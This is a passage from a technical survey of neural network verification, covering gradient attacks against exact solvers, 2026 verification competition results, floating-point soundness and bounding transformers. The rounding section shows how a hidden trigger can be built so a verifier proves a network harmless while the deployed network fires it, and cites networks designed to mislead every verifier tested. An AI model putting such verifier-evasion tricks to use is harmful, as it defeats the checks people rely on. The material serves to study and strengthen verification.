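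The most closely related work comes from operations research, where a trained network often replaces a computationally intensive simulation and the goal is to find the input with the best predicted result. This is the same problem as finding a worst-case input. *Optimizing Objective Functions from Trained ReLU Neural Networks via Sampling* (2022) notes that exact integer programs don't scale easily and solves a sequence of restricted ones instead. Tong and colleagues replace these with linear programs, which take less computation, and find better solutions as networks grow. *Optimization over Trained Neural Networks* (2025) uses gradient-based algorithms to reach still larger networks. All three methods use the network's linear regions to find good witnesses, but they give up the certificate in order to scale.

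### Sigmoid, softmax and other smooth functions

Leaky ReLUs and max-pooling layers are piecewise linear, so everything above applies to them with minor changes. The sigmoid, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), is a smooth curve with no linear pieces, so fixing the sign of z doesn't make it linear, and no finite set of linear inequalities and on-off variables describes it exactly.

Bound propagation still works, because it only needs one line above the curve and one below it on the interval from L to U. Salman and colleagues give the tightest convex relaxations for several such functions. For tanh, a rescaled version of the sigmoid, the boundary of this relaxation consists of two straight segments and parts of the curve. To improve the bound, the verifier splits the interval and draws new lines on each part. On an interval of width w, a straight line between two points of the sigmoid stays within about 0.012w²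 of the curve, so halving the interval cuts this limit by a factor of four.

With ReLUs, a finite number of splits makes the network exactly linear in every case. With a sigmoid, splitting shrinks the error quickly but never to zero. Given enough time, a verifier can make the gap between the witness and the certificate as small as required, but it may keep splitting forever if the maximum exactly equals the threshold. It can still guarantee an answer to within a stated tolerance.

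Verifiers vary in their support for this kind of splitting. α,β-CROWN's GenBaB method extends branch and bound to general nonlinear functions. For sigmoid and tanh, Marabou has a separate procedure that solves a relaxed problem, checks whether the solution lies on the true curve, and tightens the relaxation if it doesn't. For other smooth functions, Marabou's mixed-integer mode has only a relaxation, so it may prove a property or leave it undecided.

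Softmax turns a list of scores into positive weights that add up to 1. When it is the last step of a classifier, a verifier can often ignore it, because the label with the highest score also gets the highest weight. Softmax is harder to handle inside a network because every weight depends on every score. Suppose there are two scores, each between −1 and 1. Each weight reaches its maximum of 0.88 when its own score is 1 and the other is −1. Each limit is exact on its own, but together they allow a total of 1.76, when the true total is always 1. A tighter relaxation has to account for how the weights depend on each other.

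## Gradient search and exact verification compared by experiment

For small networks, researchers can measure how well a gradient search does, because an exact verifier shows which bad inputs exist.

### How far an attack is from the smallest change

In *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017) compared a gradient attack with an exact solver on a handwritten-digit classifier with fewer than 100 hidden neurons. They fixed a wrong label and looked for the smallest change to an image that produces it, rather than fixing the permitted set and maximising the output. The attack, Carlini–Wagner, uses gradient descent to minimise the size of the change plus a penalty that applies until the classifier chooses the wrong label. They then gave the attack's result to the exact solver Reluplex and used it to check repeatedly whether a smaller change would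 work, until they had located the minimum to within 0.001.

Ten images with nine wrong labels each gave 90 searches. When the size of a change was measured by the largest change to any one pixel, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, Reluplex finished 38 of them. In those 38, the attack's changes averaged 0.042 and the true minima averaged 0.038. On a copy of the network with adversarial training, Reluplex finished 81 searches, and the corresponding averages were 0.211 and 0.193. For both networks, the true minimum was on average 11.6% smaller than the attack's result.

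An error of that size matters whenever the permitted change falls between the true minimum and the smallest change the attack can find. If the smallest successful change to an image is 0.038 and the attack can't find one below 0.042, then an attack limited to 0.040 fails and the image wrongly appears safe.

Some errors were much larger than the average. In many searches the true minimum was 30% or 40% smaller than the attack's result, and for the digit 9 on the adversarially trained network the gap ranged from 21% to 47%. If the attack did badly for one wrong label, it often did badly for others on the same image, because the gradient initially led away from the best solution. Starting with a random step didn't help much, because in 784 dimensions a random step rarely goes in the right direction. When the search started with a small step towards the true minimum, gradient descent found it.

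The exact minima also showed that adversarial training made bad inputs rarer, not just harder to find, which attacks alone could not establish. In the 35 searches that finished on both networks, it raised the average minimum from 0.039 to 0.165, a factor of 4.2. Because the minima are exact, no future attack can change that result for those images and that network. The attack's figures, 0.042 and 0.18, give almost the same factor.

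### How often PGD misses

Tjeng and colleagues fixed the size of the change allowed to each image and counted the test images on which some allowed change causes an error. For five digit classifiers, their mixed-integer solver determined for every test image whether such a change exists, so the count is exact. Four share a convolutional design with 4,804 ReLUs and were trained separately for each size of change. The fifth is a fully connected network with 400 ReLUs, trained on attacked images.

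| Network | Permitted change per pixel | Errors with no change | Errors PGD found | True errors | Share of successful attacks PGD missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 0.1 | 1.89% | 4.11% | 4.38% | 11% |
| Fully connected | 0.1 | 4.02% | 9.03% | 9.74% | 12% |
| Convolutional | 0.2 | 4.23% | 9.54% | 10.68% | 18% |
| Convolutional | 0.3 | 11.40% | 22.70% | 25.79% | 21% |
| Convolutional | 0.4 | 26.13% | 39.22% | 48.98% | 43% |

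The last column gives the success rate q from the earlier formula, which falls from 89% in the first row to 57% in the last. It leaves out images that the network already gets wrong, since they need no attack. If there is a 50% chance that a bad input exists before the search, a failed search lowers it to about 10% in the first row and 30% in the last. PGD was far more likely to miss when the smallest successful change was close to the limit, which is consistent with the gap that Carlini and his co-authors measured.

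Fast, incomplete verifiers estimated the smallest change that causes a misclassification less accurately than attacks did. Tjeng and colleagues computed this minimum exactly for small digit classifiers and compared it with the lower bounds that several such verifiers could prove. The best bound was less than half the true minimum, so a network that resists changes of up to 0.1 would be certified only for changes below 0.05. The networks had not been trained in a way that makes such proofs easier.

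The solver didn't always finish within its limit of 20 minutes per image. On one fully connected network with only 500 ReLUs, PGD found an error rate of 11.51%, and the solver could show only that the true rate was between 14.36% and 30.81%.

### The same gap in 2026

These results date from 2017 to 2019, and both methods have improved since. The 2026 verification competition provides a rough update because it included an intentionally minimal entry called SuperSimple. SuperSimple looks for violations with PGD and then tries to prove the property by bound propagation without splitting, so every violation it reports comes from PGD. The table compares its counts, as reported by Ladner and colleagues, with the highest count by any entrant.

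| Benchmark | Violations found by SuperSimple's PGD | Most found by any tool |
|---|---|---|
| safeNLP (sentence classifiers) | 662 | 662 |
| CORA (small image classifiers) | 126 | 127 |
| CIFAR-100 (photographs) | 33 | 33 |
| TinyImageNet (photographs) | 35 | 39 |
| ACAS Xu (aircraft collision) | 38 | 47 |
| SAT ReLU (logic formulas) | 34 | 50 |
| ML4ACOPF (power grids) | 0 | 6 |
| SoundnessBench (planted violations) | 0 | 45 |

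PGD looks almost perfect in the first four rows and useless in the last two, partly because of how the problems were chosen. The CIFAR-100 benchmark includes some images with adversarial examples by design, about 18% of the total. The power-grid benchmark uses thresholds set so that a simple PGD attack would fail. The right-hand column is also not always the true count, since some questions in these benchmarks remain open.

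ACAS Xu gives the most reliable figure, because its questions predate the competition, nobody filtered them by attack, and three tools settled every one. PGD missed 9 of the 47 violations, or 19%, which is close to the middle of the range from Tjeng's experiments. N2v, another entrant that uses PGD, also found 38 violations, but not all the same ones. Combining different attacks would therefore have found more, but without the verifiers nobody would have known how many remained.

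### Planted counterexamples

In the 2023 competition, the Marabou team reported proofs for every question in a benchmark of small vision transformers. No participant found a violation, and the judges only later traced the perfect score to a problem with how Marabou used an external solver. Zhou and colleagues cite this case as a reason for building SoundnessBench, which includes planted counterexamples so that the right answer is known in advance.

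Planting counterexamples is hard because verifiers usually run an attack first, and a counterexample that the attack finds doesn't test the proof procedure. Zhou and colleagues made two adjustments to the training to keep the planted inputs hidden. They stopped rewarding the network once the wrong label won by a fixed margin, because a large margin made the planted input easier for attacks to find. They also trained on attacks from several recent rounds, because training against only the newest attack tended to undo the defence against older ones. Half of the images had no planted counterexample, so a developer couldn't pass by assuming that every property was false.

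The benchmark exposed errors in Marabou as well as in the two verifiers with the shared library bug. An independent attack would have been unlikely to reveal the errors in Marabou.

The 2026 competition used a version with 60 questions about two networks. α,β-CROWN found 45 violations and Vibecheck found 39, while SuperSimple's PGD found none. The α,β-CROWN team proposed this benchmark, so it may favor their tool, but Vibecheck comes from a different university. Exact verifiers have an advantage here because branch and bound steadily shrinks the region that could contain a counterexample.

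The competition's vision-transformer benchmark still has no planted answers. In 2026 a tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 questions, typically in about a second each, while α,β-CROWN proved 123 and no tool found a violation. ACT's result may be correct, but the competition has no way to confirm it. The benchmark's designers had removed questions for which PGD found a violation, and Ladner and colleagues include the designers' warning that the benchmark may therefore fail to expose unsound tools. On two other benchmarks, the judges marked ten of ACT's answers wrong.

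### What verifiers can settle now

The competition's main track had 3,373 questions about 467 networks. α,β-CROWN settled 94% of them and Vibecheck 92%.

| Tool | Proved | Refuted | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1,982 | 1,182 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 1,947 | 1,161 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 1,586 | 1,093 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,639 | 998 | 94 |
| Bright | 1,026 | 1,022 | 0 |
| NNV | 1,028 | 963 | 0 |
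| CORA | 878 | 898 | 1 |
| N2v | 632 | 1,045 | 0 |
| ACT | 799 | 759 | 10 |
| SuperSimple | 544 | 1,007 | 14 |
| nnenum | 683 | 695 | 58 |
| SobolBox | 204 | 355 | 2 |
| Agate | 254 | 0 | 955 |

The totals aren't a fair ranking, because some teams entered only half the benchmarks. "Proved" also means different things for different tools. SobolBox's claims rest on a search, and NNV and N2v include a statistical method that gives only probabilistic guarantees.

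The networks range from about 100 parameters to 138 million. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties in the benchmark for the largest network, VGG-16, an image classifier from 2014. But it left 77 of 200 properties unresolved on a benchmark of vision transformers with at most 76,000 parameters.

The difference comes mostly from how much of the input can change. Some of the VGG-16 questions let a single pixel vary, while others let all 150,528 input values vary slightly. One pixel directly affects only a small patch of the first convolutional layer, so a small change to it leaves most ReLUs stable, and there is little to search however many parameters the network has. α,β-CROWN finished 15 of the 18 questions in under 30 seconds each. The other three, presumably those that allowed the most change, took between 1,051 and 1,103 seconds.

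In the transformer benchmark, each of the 3,072 input values can change by 1/255, and the attention layers contain functions that are harder to bound than a ReLU. The designers also removed the easy questions. Letting every pixel take any value makes verification even harder, which is why Fischetti and Jo struggled with a network of only 70 ReLUs. A parameter count is therefore a poor measure of what a verifier has achieved unless the set of permitted inputs is also reported.

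Even the function that a network computes doesn't determine the running time. The competition's ReluSplitter benchmark takes existing questions and rewrites the networks so that they compute the same function with more unstable ReLUs. One way to do this uses the identity

z = c + ReLU(z − c) − ReLU(c − z),

which holds for every z. If z is always between 1 and 3, its own ReLU is always on and needs no split, but with c = 2 the two ReLUs on the right can each be on or off. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck settled all 120 questions in this benchmark. PyRAT settled 94 and Bright 82.

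### Where the time runs out

Konstantin Kaulen, who also wrote SuperSimple, trained six photograph classifiers for provable robustness and for use in the competition. Such networks should be the easiest to verify, because their training rewards tight bounds. Kaulen ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image, and 2,994 of the 60,000 runs timed out. Those timeouts alone would have taken about 35 days on one machine.

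That is only 5% overall, but the rate was 14.33% for one network, and it prevents a simple comparison. Two of the six networks differ only in width and allow the same change of 2/255 per pixel:

| Network | Ordinary accuracy | Proved robust | Timed out | True robust accuracy lies between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% | 66.04% and 72.62% |
| Wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% | 60.28% and 74.61% |

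The standard network has the higher certified accuracy, but the wide one could be more robust, because the verifier couldn't decide one image in seven. A developer who chose by certified accuracy would partly be choosing the network that is easier to verify.

For the competition, Kaulen selected 60 of these questions across a range of difficulty, including 18 that had timed out. α,β-CROWN proved 27 and refuted 11 within a total limit of six hours. SuperSimple's PGD attack also found 11 violations. Neither the attack nor α,β-CROWN, the best verifier, resolved the other 22.

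### Questions about a whole operating region

Most of the questions so far concern the neighbourhood of one image. A proof for one image does not apply to the next, so a robust accuracy of 66% describes only the test set. The ACAS Xu questions instead cover ranges of distances, angles and speeds that an aircraft could meet in flight, and they need no example input. A counterexample is a particular encounter that engineers can examine.

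The benchmark checks four properties on all 45 networks and six more on one network each, which makes 186 questions. When researchers first verified these properties, the running times ranged from seconds to days, and some runs never finished. In 2026 the limit was 116 seconds per question, and α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck and PyRAT each settled all 186. They proved that the property holds in 139 cases and found violations in the other 47.

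Each network has 300 neurons, but the small number of inputs, only five, matters more. Halving the range of every input divides the region into 32 boxes, and after a few rounds the boxes are so small that most ReLUs are stable. The same step for a 784-pixel image would create 2⁷⁸⁴ boxes. With so few inputs, even sampling works well. SobolBox, which searches from evenly spread sample points, found 42 of the 47 violations, more than either PGD-based entrant.

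An ACAS Xu property concerns a single recommendation, while a collision results from a series of them and from how both aircraft move. Another benchmark in the competition, Cersyve, covers such sequences for simpler control systems. Its designers built the system's motion into the network, together with a learned function that marks some states as safe. The verifier has to prove that every marked state satisfies the safety limits and leads to another marked state. If both hold, a system that starts in a marked state stays within the limits indefinitely, by induction, although the proof covers only one step. Three tools settled all 12 questions, proving six and refuting six.

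### Rounding

Most verifiers model a network in exact arithmetic, but a running network rounds its calculations, which can make its results very different. For example, (1 + 10⁸) − 10⁸ is 1 in exact arithmetic. Single precision keeps only about seven significant digits, so 1 + 10⁸ rounds to 10⁸ and the result is 0. If the computer subtracts first, as in 1 + (10⁸ − 10⁸), it gets 1.

The rounding error is usually tiny. For a sum of 1,000 terms, it is at most about 0.00006 times the sum of the terms' absolute values, though later layers can magnify it. If a proof shows that the bad action's score stays well below the threshold, rounding won't matter. It matters when the margin is narrow, and a search for worst-case inputs looks for the inputs with the narrowest margins.

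Somebody who designs a network to deceive a verifier can make the error as large as they like. Let s be the sum above, computed in two successive layers, and let

f(x) = g(x) + ReLU(t(x) − Cs),

where g is harmless, t is a hidden response to some trigger, and C is at least as large as t ever gets. In exact arithmetic s is 1, so the last term is always zero and a verifier can correctly prove that f equals g. On a computer that rounds s to 0, the term becomes ReLU(t(x)) and the trigger works.

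Ordinary trained networks are vulnerable too. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Kai Jia and Martin Rinard (2020) developed a systematic search for inputs that violate a complete verifier's robustness claims when the network actually runs. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Attila Szász, Balázs Bánhelyi and Márk Jelasity (2025) built networks that detect the order and precision of the arithmetic used to run them and change their behaviour in response. These networks misled every verifier tested. Even a verifier that accounts perfectly for its own rounding can fail here, because its proof bounds the network's exact output instead of the output that the deployed computer produces.

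The strongest entrants rely on GPUs for speed, which makes rounding harder to control. For example, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) lists PyRAT as running without a GPU and as sound with respect to floating-point arithmetic. In 2026, PyRAT ran on a machine with a GPU, and its developers claimed this soundness only for CPUs.

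### How the judges handle disagreement

A network can be treated as an exact function or as the program that computes it, and the competition uses the program to check counterexamples. Ladner and colleagues explain that the judges ignore the output a tool reports and run the network on the reported input, using a CPU and fixed software versions.

A proof that is correct for exact arithmetic could therefore still be marked wrong because of an input that violates the property only after rounding. It would then lose 150 points, cancelling 15 correct answers at 10 points each. The fixed setup lets anyone reproduce the verdict, but Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that a borderline counterexample might fail on a different computer.

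Most of the incorrect answers in the table have more ordinary causes than rounding. An answer also counts as incorrect if it claims a violation without a valid counterexample, though this mistake doesn't make an unsafe network look safe. Most of Agate's 955 incorrect answers are of this kind, because a late bug invalidated the counterexamples it wrote out. NeuralSAT made 86 of its 94 errors on safeNLP and the other eight on SoundnessBench. α,β-CROWN's only error came on a SoundnessBench question that no other tool answered. It was probably an invalid counterexample too, because the judges would have had nothing to contradict a proof with.

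Vibecheck, one of the five tools with no recorded errors, is unusual because an AI system wrote it. Developers at Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, mostly using the model Opus 4.8, and it came second overall. A tool with no recorded errors may still have produced false proofs that no other tool exposed. This risk matters more as AI makes it easier to produce verifiers whose code few people have read closely.

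### Proofs that another program can check

A partial test that takes little compute is to run the network on sample inputs and check that every neuron stays within the limits the verifier computed for it. Any value outside those limits reveals a bug. Passing the test doesn't guarantee that the verifier is correct, since ACT includes a check of this kind and still gave ten wrong answers.

A written proof is a stronger remedy, and its checker doesn't need to repeat the search. Since bound propagation gives a valid bound for any permitted α and β, a verifier could find good values quickly on a GPU, with ordinary rounding, and save them for each case. A small separate program would then recompute the bounds with exact fractions, or round every upper bound upwards, including the limits on the hidden neurons. Errors in the search would make the recomputed bound a little looser, and the proof would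 fail only if they pushed the bound past the threshold.

Proof size is one difficulty. Another, as Zhou and colleagues point out, is that each existing proof-producing method works with only one particular verifier, whereas planted counterexamples can test any verifier. NeuralSAT's developers are among those now working on generating and checking proofs.

Checking a proof also doesn't remove the difference between the exact network and the deployed one. In the example with the hidden trigger, a checker that used exact fractions would accept the proof that f equals g, which is true of the exact function. To cover the deployed network, the proof would have to bound the rounding error at every step, for the order of operations that the deployed computer uses. If that order can vary from run to run, as it can on a GPU, the bound has to hold for every possible order.

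## From the worst case of one layer to the worst case of a transformer

The top eigenvector of a bilinear layer is its exact worst case over all vectors of a given length. Inside a language model, however, the layer only receives vectors that the earlier layers produce from some text. GPT-2 small has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so its first layer can receive at most 50,257 different vectors at a given position, in a space of 768 dimensions. The top eigenvector is almost certainly not one of them. Later layers can receive many more vectors because their inputs also depend on the preceding tokens, but the number is still finite for texts of limited length.

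An activation is reachable if some permitted input produces it. Listing the reachable activations is rarely practical, so an analysis of one layer usually replaces them with a larger, simpler set, such as a ball or a box. The maximum over this larger set may be far above the true maximum, and may occur at an unreachable activation.

### A product that is always zero

Suppose a network takes one input x in [−1, 1] and computes a = ReLU(x) and b = ReLU(−x), and the next unit outputs their product, ab. Since a is positive only when x is positive, and b only when x is negative, the product is zero for every input. But a and b each range from 0 to 1, and the exact maximum of ab over the box of all such pairs is 1. This is too high for the network because a and b depend on the same x, and the box includes pairs, such as a = b = 1, that no x can produce.

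Splitting at x = 0 solves the problem here. But a transformer contains thousands of such products, each depending on many input coordinates, so splitting soon becomes impractical.

Slack from one layer also passes through all the later ones. Suppose a layer magnifies any difference in its input by a factor of at most K (its Lipschitz constant), and bounding the layer adds new slack r. If the slack before the layer was e, the slack after it can be as large as

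K·e + r.

With r = 0.01 and K = 1, the slack after 12 layers is 0.12. With K = 2 it is about 41.

Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, report upper limits on K of 20.3, 9.4 and 11.6 for the first three layers of a four-layer toy transformer. They used these limits to bound how far the network can depart from a linear approximation when each input coordinate changes by up to 0.005. The bound was 1.15 after one layer, 10.7 after two and 125 after three. The largest departures in random samples, plus a 50% safety margin, were only 0.005, 0.013 and 0.061. Multiplying the limits assumes that each layer's output lies in the direction that the next layer magnifies most, which rarely happens in practice.

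### What attention and normalisation add

In a transformer, the vector at each position produces a query, a key and a value. An attention head scores each position j by comparing its key kⱼ with the current query q, and then averages the values vⱼ:

sⱼ = q·kⱼ/√d, output = Σⱼ aⱼvⱼ,

where d is the length of the query and the weights aⱼ are the softmax of the scores. A change to the text can change q and kⱼ together, so each score is a sum of products like ab. The weights then multiply the values, which creates more products.

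*Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* (Ataei, 2026) proves that the product of query and key, not the softmax, makes the worst case of attention hard to compute. A program can compute the exact worst case of a single head efficiently if the query is fixed, but the problem can be NP-hard with only two tokens if the query varies. Ataei solved the fixed-query problem for all 144 heads of GPT-2 small on five short texts, allowing each of the other vectors that a head reads to move by a small fraction of its length. In the 2,880 cases used to test the certificates, gradient ascent from several starts also reached the exact maximum every time.

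The search therefore found the right witnesses, and the remaining gap came from the certificates. The table gives the median gap between the upper bound and the best known value, as a share of the head's full output range. CROWN is the bound-propagation method described earlier.

| Query | Permitted change | Gap with CROWN | Gap with Ataei's method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 0.2% | 2.0% | 0.4% |
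| Fixed | 2% | 25.5% | 4.8% |
| Varying | 0.1% | 8.3% | 0.9% |
| Varying | 1% | 217% | 9.8% |

In the last row, CROWN's bound overshoots by more than twice the output's range. Ataei's method avoids this by bounding the whole head at once, but it takes 10 to 22 seconds per problem, while CROWN takes about 0.01 to 0.02 seconds.

Another approach is to bound each product better. In the example, ab is at most a, and it is also at most b. The triangle relaxation gives a ≤ 0.5(x + 1) and b ≤ 0.5(1 − x), and either of these alone still allows a maximum of 1. But ab is also at most the average of a and b, which is at most 0.5 for every x. Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, apply this idea to attention. An earlier verifier always used the same one of the two limits. They combine both with a ReLU, as in

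min(a, b) = a − ReLU(a − b),

and then optimise the slope of the line that bounds the ReLU, as α,β-CROWN does. A slope of ½ gives the average. They tested the method on ten small text classifiers, including TinyBERT, with 140 problems each, and got tighter results than the earlier verifier on most of them. They describe transformer verification as still at a very early stage.

Because softmax weights add up to 1, a verifier can sometimes prove more than it could from their separate ranges alone. Suppose the weights on three tokens lie between 0.5 and 0.7, 0.3 and 0.5, and 0.2 and 0.4. The ranges alone allow the first two weights to be equal, at 0.5. But since the first weight is at least 0.5 and the third at least 0.2, the second can be at most 0.3, which is at least 0.2 below the first. Zhang and colleagues use this constraint to prove which token a head attends to most.

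Layer normalisation subtracts the mean of a vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation. If a vector with 768 entries moves by a distance of at most ρ, the variance of the changes to its entries is at most ρ²/768. A verifier that bounds each entry separately has to allow every entry to change by almost ρ at once, which makes its bound on the variance 767 times as large.

Normalisation also limits how loose the bounds can get, because no normalised entry can be larger than √767, or about 28, before the learned rescaling, however loose the earlier bounds were. In a two-layer toy model, Zhang and colleagues found that using this limit reduced the average width of the output bounds from 4,481 to 8.3. But the limit holds for every possible input, so a bound that has reached it gives no information about the particular set of inputs being studied.

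Bounding operations separately causes a similar excess across a whole transformer block, which is attention followed by an ordinary two-layer network. When a block's input changes by a small δ, a linear approximation misses roughly ½δᵀHδ of the change in output. The exact maximum of this quadratic over changes of length ρ is ½ρ² times the largest eigenvalue of H, if that eigenvalue is positive. Methods that bound each operation separately give roughly ½ρ² times the sum of all the positive eigenvalues, or more. In a test on several GPT-2 blocks, Ataei predicted that this would make bounds too high by a median factor of 140, and CROWN's bounds were somewhat looser than predicted. Choosing better slopes doesn't remove the excess, just as it can't overcome the convex relaxation barrier in ReLU networks.

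### A proof about every text of a given length

For a one-layer transformer, the slack can be small enough to prove something about actual text. *Provably Overwhelming Transformer Models with Designed Inputs* (Stambler, Nezhadi and Coudron, 2025) considers prompts that start with a fixed string, end with a fixed token, and have up to n free tokens in between. In the paper's terms, the string "overwhelms" the model if the model's next token is the same whatever the free tokens are.

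Their proof compares two numbers:

1. They fill the free positions with arbitrary tokens, run the model, and record the margin between its two highest-scoring next tokens.
2. They compute an upper bound W on how far any token's score can move when the free tokens change.

If W is less than half the margin, the leading token stays ahead. For example, with a margin of 3 and W = 1.4, the leading token can fall by at most 1.4 and any other token can rise by at most 1.4, so the margin is still at least 0.2.

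To find W, the algorithm bounds the scaling factors in the normalisation step over all possible fillings, then the attention scores, and then the output of each part of the layer. If the bound is too loose for a proof, the algorithm returns "inconclusive", so the method is sound but incomplete. The model has a standard design, with normalisation, ReLUs and position encoding, but lacks the usual mask that hides later tokens. The experiments used fixed strings of up to 500 tokens and let the free tokens vary only among reorderings of a single string, which makes a proof easier.

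This kind of result would be useful for a safety evaluation, because an overwhelming string could make a model ignore part of its instructions. The permitted set also contains only real token sequences. However, Stambler and colleagues acknowledge that the bounds are too loose to be useful for deeper models, where they would have to multiply Lipschitz constants.

### Proofs that use an explanation of the network

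Knowing how a network works could reduce the slack, because a proof can then treat the important parts precisely and bound only the rest. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) tested this on 151 transformers, each with one layer and a single attention head. The transformers were trained from different random starts to pick the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63, and their average accuracy was 99.92%.

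They first worked out the algorithm. The head pays more attention to larger numbers, by a factor of about 3.4 for each increase of 1, and copies the number it attends to. They then wrote 102 proof strategies that use this explanation to different degrees. Each strategy is a program that takes a model's weights and returns a lower bound on the model's accuracy, with a proof of that bound. The bound is on average accuracy over all 16.8 million possible inputs, but the shorter proofs assume the worst case for whatever the explanation leaves out.

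| Strategy | Approximate number of operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run the model on every input | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check sequences with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use the full explanation | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, without one refinement | 2 million | 34.9% |

The second strategy bounds each remaining sequence by the worst of the simpler sequences that use the same numbers. It takes about four million times fewer operations than running every input and lowers the guaranteed accuracy by less than five percentage points. The guarantee falls quickly as proofs get shorter still. Although the models are almost always right, one of the weakest strategies guaranteed an accuracy of only 0.0003%.

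The obstacle is what Gross and colleagues call structureless noise. For example, the attention scores depend slightly on the position of each number. Removing this dependence barely changed average accuracy, from 99.92% to 99.93%. But in a short proof, we have to assume that the small leftover terms always combine in the most harmful way.

If 64 leftover terms each have a size of 0.1 and random signs, their sum is typically about 0.8, but it reaches 6.4 in the worst case, when all the signs agree. Checking which combinations of signs occur would tighten the bound but lengthen the proof, and the most thorough check would run the model on every input. Each further layer multiplies and recombines the terms, so the worst case moves further from what happens in practice.

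Another difficulty is that a person had to write the proofs for each task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) describes a way to automate this using a crosscoder, a separate network that represents the activity in all of a model's layers with one shared set of features. The paper bounds the crosscoder's error layer by layer, with the same K·e + r formula as above. When several features act on the same neuron, the proof uses only the strongest and treats the rest as error, which makes up part of r.

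In a language model with 33 million parameters, trained on children's stories, the strongest feature accounted for 30% of the total feature strength at a typical neuron. Adding a training penalty on the other features raised this share to 60% and barely reduced the crosscoder's accuracy. The resulting bounds are informative for a single layer of neurons but not for the full model, so the method doesn't yet give a useful guarantee about a language model's performance.

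### Pretrained models in 2026

The best verifier in the 2026 competition could not settle many questions even on small vision transformers, and GPT-2 small has more than 1,000 times as many parameters. Exact answers are possible for still smaller models. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) uses a solver to check a transformer with about 8,000 parameters that closes quotation marks and brackets. Each task has only 128 inputs, so running the model on all of them would establish what it does. The solver also proves that the model's behaviour survives small changes to its internal activations. The model uses a piecewise linear activation function, and switching a modified GPT-2 to one had almost no effect on how well it predicted text.

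For GPT-2 itself, Zhang and colleagues let every coordinate of every token's embedding change by up to ε and ask whether the model's most likely next token stays the same. They report a guarantee that it does for 98% of 50 texts at ε = 0.0005, 92% at 0.001 and 40% at 0.002. They estimate that a change of 0.001 to 0.002 is 3% to 7% of the distance to the nearest different token, so no other text lies within the permitted changes.

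These guarantees are estimates rather than proofs. Carrying bounds through the layers one at a time fails quickly. In the four-layer toy model with ε = 0.005, it certified 12.5% of attention patterns in the third layer and none in the fourth. Zhang and colleagues therefore replace all the layers with a single linear approximation around the original text. A proof would need an upper bound on the approximation's error, but they measure the error at a few dozen random points and multiply the largest value by a safety factor. For GPT-2, they also estimate from 20 random samples how far the model's final activations can move, and this estimate determines the result for all but 20 tokens in the vocabulary.

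The safety factor was originally 1.5. With that value, PGD changed the predicted token for two texts that the method had certified. Raising the factor to 2.0 removed both errors and lowered the share of texts certified at ε = 0.002 from 54% to 40%. No attack then contradicted any of the GPT-2 guarantees, but this is weak evidence because the factor was chosen to pass that test.

Zhang and colleagues nevertheless call all their certified results sound because they can always fall back on a proven error bound. But they don't use that bound for these results, and in the toy model it was at least 75 times as large as the padded estimate. Their figures for the toy model's last layer also appear to include false guarantees. They report certifying 85% of 40 attention patterns at ε = 0.005, but attacks broke 20% of the 40. If both figures are right, the attacks broke at least two certified patterns.

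Their results for attention in the first layer don't have this problem, because no earlier layers need approximating. In GPT-2 at ε = 0.001, they proved that the token with the most attention stays the same in 70.2% of cases, compared with 43.5% for CROWN. Attacks failed to change this token in 72.7% of cases, so the proofs cover nearly all the cases they could. They also compared two heads that earlier researchers had both identified as detecting repeated names. At ε = 0.0005, the method proved that one head kept its main target on all 60 test sentences, but could prove this for the other on only one. This suggests that the heads may differ in reliability, which the earlier researchers had not noticed, though the proofs cover only one of the twelve layers.

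### Exact answers about an approximation

Another option is to replace a difficult part of the model with a simpler function whose maximum is easy to compute. Let f be the true output and g the approximation, and suppose that they never differ by more than δ on the permitted set. If the exact maximum of g is M, reached at x*, then

M − δ ≤ f(x*) ≤ max f ≤ M + δ.

Computing the maximum of g exactly therefore gives the maximum of f to within δ. If δ is unknown, the maximum of g gives no upper bound on f.

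Deep causal transcoding uses approximations of this kind to look for hidden behaviours in language models. It considers a slice of the model, from an early layer to a much later one, and looks for vectors that cause a large change in the later layer when added to the activations in the early one. One version approximates the slice by a quadratic. For a fixed direction u in the later layer, the effect of adding a vector θ is approximately

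g(θ) = b·θ + ½θᵀHθ,

where b and H contain the first and second derivatives of the effect in direction u. The largest value of g over vectors of a fixed length is the solution of the trust-region problem from the section on quadratic components, so a program can find and certify it. If the search also has to choose the best u, the second-order part becomes a problem about a three-dimensional array, of the kind that Hillar and Lim proved NP-hard.

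The quadratic approximation may be accurate close to the original activations. In the test on GPT-2 blocks, Ataei searched for the largest possible nonlinear part of the change and compared it with the maximum of the quadratic approximation. The two agreed to within 1.5% when the input moved by at most 0.1% of its length. However, those slices contained only one block and the normalisation after it, and a vector strong enough to change a model's behaviour would usually have to be much larger than 0.1% of the input's length.

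The approximation can be badly wrong far from the starting point. For the worked example f(x) = 3·ReLU(x − 0.6) + ReLU(−x), a quadratic approximation at x = 0.3 is zero everywhere because f is zero near that point. Maximizing the approximation exactly gives 0, but the true maximum of f is 1.2. The approximation would also miss a hidden trigger that has no effect near the starting point.

Adding more terms to a Taylor approximation doesn't necessarily make it more accurate. At z = 5 the sigmoid function is about 0.99, but its quadratic approximation around zero gives 1.75 and its degree-nine approximation gives about 31. *Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems* (2026) shows the effect on a layer of sigmoids with inputs between about −5 and 5. A Taylor approximation around the centre gives a set of outputs about 100 wide, although a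 sigmoid's output always lies between 0 and 1. Chebyshev polynomials of the same degree, which fit the function over the whole interval, give nearly the correct set.

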